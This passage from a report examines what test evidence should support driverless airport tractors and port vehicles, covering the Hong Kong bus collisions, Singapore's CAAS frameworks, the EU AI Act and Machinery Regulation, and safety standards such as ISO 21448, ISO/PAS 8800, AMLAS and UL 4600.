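If the command did override the obstacle detection, the missing evidence concerns the remote-control centre. Under Singapore's circular, which took effect 19 days before this collision, CAAS expects a vehicle to carry out a remote command only if the vehicle itself assesses the command as safe. Phase 3 of both frameworks tests what happens when a vehicle is stuck behind an obstacle and, where relevant, when the control centre issues an unsafe command. A useful version of this test would put part of a tow tractor in the lane, tell the bus to proceed and check that it refuses. Testers could also show operators live views of partly blocked lanes and count how often the operators wrongly judge the lane to be clear.

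How the two collisions would count under Framework 2 depends heavily on the meaning of "attributable". If a developer wanted to use these buses' record in Singapore, the June collision would probably disqualify it, since both vehicles were driverless and the airport responded by changing their software. The August collision is harder to classify because it looks like an officer's mistake. But CAAS defines the AV system to include the procedures that support its safe operation, and these arguably include a procedure that lets one mistaken command cause a collision. The tractors are a different model, so neither collision would necessarily count against them.

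### Does Hong Kong's system suit Singapore?

In a column for The Standard (2026), the engineer Edmund Leung argues that the system developed in Hong Kong is "well suited" to Singapore. He points out that Singapore handled 374,000 aircraft movements in 2025 and Hong Kong 394,730, a difference of about 5%.

A baggage tractor's risk depends on what it encounters on its route, while the number of flights shows only roughly how busy an airport is. Two airports with equal traffic can differ in how often tractors cross paths with taxiing aircraft, how many junctions lack signals, where crews leave their equipment and how well the roads are lit. Flight counts also don't reflect Hong Kong's rule giving driverless vehicles priority, which may have kept the software there from encountering many situations that it would face under ordinary give-way rules.

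A made-up example shows how much a different mix of driving situations could matter. Suppose the tractors had driven all three million km in Hong Kong without an incident. If Changi had the same mix of situations, that record would support an upper limit of one incident per million km. Suppose instead that 10% of the driving at Changi takes place where the tractor has to give way to other traffic, and that only 3,000 km of the Hong Kong record were in such places. Bishop and Povyakalo's formula then gives an upper limit of one incident per 10,000 km, which is a hundred times higher.

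Better arguments for the claim are that both airports use tractors from the same maker and that Hong Kong's have worked in mixed traffic and on aircraft stands for years. The two fleets may still differ in sensors and software, and nobody has published a comparison that would show whether they meet CAAS's definition of the same system.

When Hong Kong's authorities approved a trial of driverless buses on the road between the airport and the nearby bridge port, they required a backup operator on board at all times during the initial stage, according to the Hong Kong government. They have not, then, treated the airside record as sufficient for other surroundings. Moving from the apron to a public road changes the surroundings more than moving from Hong Kong's apron to Singapore's, though the distance is far shorter.

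The best evidence that the driverless tractors suit Changi is the 20,000 km they have driven there. Airport World reports that they have made more than 5,000 test trips and are meant to work by day, at night and in heavy rain. This record supports their use between the baggage areas of Terminals 1 and 4. It is weaker support for the route between Terminal 2's baggage area and 35 aircraft stands, where Changi planned to add six tractors in 2026, because tractors on the stands will come much closer to parked aircraft, loaders, chocks and people bending over cargo. For work on the stands, Hong Kong's experience since 2023 is more relevant than its total distance, provided the airport can supply the number of stand visits, the objects the tractors encountered and the times they failed to detect one.

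## What European law and the safety standards ask of test data

European law describes the qualities that test data must have and leaves developers to show that their data have them. It sets no figures like those of Singapore's aviation regulator, which tells applicants how far a driverless vehicle must drive at the airport. The main safety standards for learned perception take the same approach as European law.

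A port is a good test case for these texts. Suppose a driverless tractor will carry containers between the quay and the storage stacks, and its developer offers a person detector that scored well on a road benchmark. At the port, nearly everyone wears a reflective vest, wet steel reflects people and floodlights, and cranes move containers overhead.

### Article 10 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets its strictest rules for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 10*, in the European Commission's online copy of the current text, requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use. Developers must consider what they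 assume the data represent, whether they have enough suitable data, and how to close any gaps that prevent compliance.

The article does not explain the four kinds of setting, but they are easy to apply to the port. Its weather and floodlights belong to the geographical setting, and the cranes to the contextual one. The behavioural setting differs too because dockworkers, unlike pedestrians on a street, crouch beside containers to release the locks that hold them. The functional setting includes the tractor's camera height and stopping distance.

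Several data sets may meet the requirements together, so a road benchmark could supply thousands of ordinary pedestrians while a smaller set from the port covers vests, crouching workers and wet steel. For systems that involve no training, the rules apply only to the test data.

Local data also bring a legal advantage. Under *Recital 122*, part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a system trained and tested on data that reflect its setting is presumed to meet the relevant data requirement. A developer with only road data can still comply, but has to argue that the data are good enough for a port. The presumption does not cover accuracy or robustness, so a detector could satisfy the data rule and still miss too many people.

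### Which systems the article reaches

As of December 2026, no developer has to comply with Article 10. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities were not ready. It also removed machinery from the products to which Article 10 will apply directly.

| Example of a perception system | Does Article 10 apply directly? | Date |
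|---|---|---|
| Tunnel cameras that close the road when a person is on it | Yes, if they are a safety component of traffic management | 2 December 2027 |
| Camera that stops a chairlift when someone falls | Yes, if the product needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Driverless warehouse truck or port tractor | No, but machinery law must reflect the same requirements | By 2 August 2028 |
| Road vehicles, trains and aircraft under their own approval rules | No, but the Commission must take the requirements into account in new sector rules | No single date |

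For cars, trains and aircraft, the AI Act mostly instructs the people who write the sector rules. EASA's proposals for aviation are one result. A manufacturer cannot tell from Article 10 how the final rules will treat data collected outside the setting where the system will be used.

The 2026 amendments also narrowed the definition of "safety component". A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Union explains that systems meant only for convenience, automation or better performance do not serve a safety function. If a safety laser scanner stops the port tractor and the learned detector only makes it slow down earlier, the detector might fall outside the definition. It would still be a safety component if its failure put people at risk, even if it were labelled a convenience feature.

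Where Article 10 does apply, all units of a model are exempt if at least one was lawfully on the market before the start date, unless the design changes significantly. A new location is not in itself a design change. A maker could therefore sell an unchanged chairlift camera after 2028 to resorts with very different light and snow without meeting the article's data requirements.

### Machinery from January 2027

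The port tractor falls under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Machinery Regulation, provided that it is not a type-approved road vehicle. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers assess most machinery themselves, but they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated, for two kinds of learned safety function:

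- safety components sold separately, with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches"
- systems of the same kind built into a machine, unless they have already been on the market as separate products

According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* as first published (2023), the reasons are that such systems depend on data and are opaque, autonomous and connected, which can make harm more likely and more severe. The preamble adds that a machine does not need a new outside assessment merely because its builder installs a component that has already passed one.

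This exception saves money, but a notified body might assess a person detector on warehouse data, and a tractor maker could then install it in a port vehicle without any notified body examining images from a port. The tractor maker would still have to assess the risks of the intended use. The instructions must also describe where the machine is meant to travel and work, so a port that bought a tractor meant for warehouses could at least see the mismatch.

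The European Union requires an autonomous mobile machine to work inside a protected enclosure or to detect "any human, domestic animal or any other obstacle" nearby that could create a risk. Some machines need both safeguards. A closed-set detector that reports only people cannot meet the detection requirement on its own, so an unfenced port tractor also needs a way to detect obstacles without classifying them.

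The control system must also carry out its safety functions even when a remote supervisor gives a command. If the officer's command in the second Hong Kong bus collision switched off obstacle detection, a machine designed that way would not meet this requirement.

The rules on test data are much less specific. If sensor data control safety-related operations, the manufacturer's technical file must describe, where appropriate, the data, the testing, and the system's capabilities and limitations. The regulation sets no maximum miss rate or minimum number of tests. A manufacturer might accurately report that a tractor was tested only on public roads, but would still have to show that it is safe in a port.

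### Do frozen networks count as self-evolving?

Most person detectors stop learning before they go on sale, so it is unclear whether they count as "self-evolving". The European Union excludes from that category software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A manufacturer could argue that the exclusion covers a frozen network, since its behaviour changes only when someone installs an update.

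Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, takes the opposite view. It argues that even a frozen network counts, because the network evolved during training and the results appear during operation. Companies like Intertek stand to gain from a broad reading, but the reasons in the preamble support it. A frozen detector depends on its training data as much as one that continues to learn, and its decisions are as hard to inspect, although the word "evolving" describes it poorly.

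Official guidance has not settled the question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission released four chapters of its own guide in the autumn of 2026, on subjects such as vibration and seat restraints. In October, the drafting group had not fully approved the text on AI safety functions, and the text on autonomous mobile machines was unfinished. The Commission's guide will not be legally binding even when it is complete.

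The answer matters less for a person detector sold separately as a protective device. Such devices are on another list, and their makers can avoid a notified body only if suitable harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements. The laser scanner standard does not cover complex object classification, so the maker of a learned detector could not rely on it to avoid a notified body. For a frozen network that the manufacturer builds into the tractor, the answer could determine whether anyone outside the company examines the test data.

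It could also determine which data rules apply later. By August 2028, the Commission has to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including Article 10. Under the Act, whether a product's safety component is high-risk depends partly on whether the product needs outside assessment. A frozen detector that is exempt from the assessment might therefore be exempt from the new data requirements too. Until the Commission clarifies this, it is safer for the tractor's manufacturer to involve a notified body.

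### ISO 21448 and the unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 (2022) deals with hazards that arise in road vehicles when nothing has broken. A camera and a computer may work exactly as designed, for instance, while the detector misses a person because of glare. The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, shown here with examples from the port:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a standing worker in dry daylight, whom the detector finds reliably | Area 2: glare from wet steel that is known to hide a worker |
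| Unknown | Area 4: an unforeseen scene that causes no problem | Area 3: an unforeseen scene in which the tractor hits someone |

Developers look for the conditions that trigger failures, improve the system or restrict its use, and test until the remaining risk from areas 2 and 3 is acceptable. They set the acceptance criteria and testing targets themselves, since the standard prescribes no general miss rate.

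An assessor would ask how the developer searched for hazardous scenarios at the port. Citing the road benchmark would be a poor answer, because it cannot reveal failures in scenes it does not contain. It would help to observe the port before the tractor starts work and to interview dockworkers and crane drivers, who know where people step out unexpectedly.

Nobody can list the unknown scenarios, but a rule from statistics, the Good–Turing estimate, indicates how often new kinds will appear:

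share of future encounters of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all encounters observed

If reviewers sort 2,000 randomly chosen encounters at the port and find 14 kinds that occurred only once, about 0.7% of future encounters will be of a kind they have not seen. At worst, the system would miss all of these, which would add 0.7 percentage points to the miss rate. The estimate depends on how finely the reviewers divide encounters into kinds, and it assumes that the port does not change. It also cannot show which of the new encounters will be dangerous.

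### Data requirements in ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this work to AI components in road vehicles. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component from the hazards of the whole vehicle. They then treat each data set as an engineered product, with its own requirements, design, checks and maintenance. The specification sets no standard data set size or maximum miss rate.

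For the port, an assessor could start with a requirement such as "detect a crouching worker in time to stop on wet ground" and ask which test images support it. A public road benchmark was not designed for this requirement, so the developer has to find any relevant images, check their labels and show how many there are. The data set also needs maintenance, because a change to the workers' clothing or the floodlights can make it unsuitable.

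Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. Its six stages run from defining the component's role to checking it in the finished system. The safety case for SMIRK, the simulated emergency braking system, followed this method, but SMIRK's developers set the 7% limit on missed pedestrians themselves.

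AMLAS sorts data requirements under four headings, each of which leads to a question about the road benchmark:

- **Relevance:** do the images resemble what the tractor's cameras will record at the port?
- **Completeness:** do they include crouching workers, floodlights, wet steel and people partly hidden by crane legs?
- **Accuracy:** did the annotators label those hidden people correctly?
- **Balance:** are there enough examples of each important condition to measure the miss rate?

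The method also calls for verification data that the developers did not use to build the model. A well-known public benchmark is weak in this respect because, even if nobody trained on its test images, developers may have compared dozens of versions of a model by their scores on it and kept the best.

### UL 4600 and monitoring in service

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. It lists many topics the safety case must address but sets no general pass mark for perception. Many of its examples come from road vehicles. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are formally limited to road vehicles, so a port developer would use them by choice.

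Under UL 4600, an assessor would ask why the developer believes the road results apply at the port and what would show that this belief was wrong. The standard calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service to test the claims in the safety case. If one claim is that the detector finds 99% of workers within stopping distance, the operator could compare the detector's output with the laser scanner's and with reviewed video. A result of 97% would mean the claim was wrong, even if the tractor had not hit anyone.

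### The evidence for a port

The port's safety case divides in much the same way under each of these texts. The benchmark supports some claims, others need data from the port, and a few depend on decisions or controls that no data set can replace.

| Claim about the port tractor | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Detector A finds more pedestrians on roads than detector B | Road benchmark |
| The detector has weaknesses that would rule it out early, such as missing people close to the vehicle | Road benchmark, scored by distance |
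| It finds workers in reflective vests by day and night | Port data or staged tests |
| It does not mistake reflections in wet steel for people, or overlook people because of them | Port data in rain and after rain |
| It finds workers who are crouching or partly behind a crane leg | Staged tests |
| The tractor stays out from under hanging containers | A port rule, then tests that the tractor follows it |
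| The remaining risk is acceptable | A decision about the whole system, informed by tests |
| The evidence will still apply next year | Monitoring, and new tests after changes |

A large benchmark can provide little evidence about a particular group, such as people in reflective vests. Suppose a benchmark contains 2,000 people within stopping distance and the detector misses 20, or 1%. Only 40 of the people wear reflective vests, and the detector finds them all. If those 40 are a random and independent sample of people in vests, the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate for such people is about 7%. The other 1,960 people do little to lower that limit unless the developer can show that vests make no difference to detection. The 40 may also be road workers in daylight, who provide little evidence about how well the detector finds someone whose vest shines brightly in the tractor's headlights.

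Staged tests could fill much of this gap. Suppose the assessor wants to show a miss rate of at most about 1% for each of the 12 combinations of worker (standing, crouching or partly hidden), light (day or night) and ground (dry or wet). At 300 independent encounters without a miss per combination, the team needs 3,600 encounters, which would take 120 hours at two minutes each. Mannequins would avoid putting workers at risk, but the team would have to vary the mannequins' clothing, posture and position.

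Hanging containers are a case of concept shift, because empty ground ahead may be forbidden while a crane is holding a container above it, outside the camera's view. Even with a perfect person detector, the tractor could still drive under the load. The port first has to set the rule for driving under hanging containers, and a direct signal from the crane may be a better safeguard than more images.

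Test data also cannot determine how many missed workers are acceptable, because that depends on the whole system. For example, reducing the machine's speed might improve safety more than adding another 10,000 images.

### What "representative" should mean

The AI Act's data article never defines "representative", so critics can fairly complain that developers do not know when they have done enough. The appliedAI Institute's *Data Governance* also criticises the article for lacking a comprehensive definition of data governance. The data need only be "sufficiently" representative, complete "to the best extent possible" and suited to the setting "to the extent required by the intended purpose". Two assessors could disagree about whether the same road benchmark qualifies for the port, and both could find support in the text.

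The usual defence of not setting a fixed share of local images is that the safety argument is meant to be specific to each site. A fixed share would be too strict for a slow truck in a fenced warehouse and too lenient for a fast tractor among dockworkers. It would also be easy to meet with thousands of pictures of an empty quay. For similar reasons, HORIBA MIRA recommended against a single limit for acceptable risk.

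This is a good reason not to put one number in the law, but it does not justify leaving the method open too. For a miss rate, a workable definition would require test data to include every condition that noticeably affects misses, with enough examples of each and in proportions the assessor can compare with those at the site. The law could require developers to list those conditions, state how common each is at the site, and report which objects and situations they have not tested. The tractor's developer would then have to report that the benchmark contains 40 people in reflective vests and none on wet steel. The Commission could include this requirement in the machinery rules due by August 2028 without prescribing a single miss rate.
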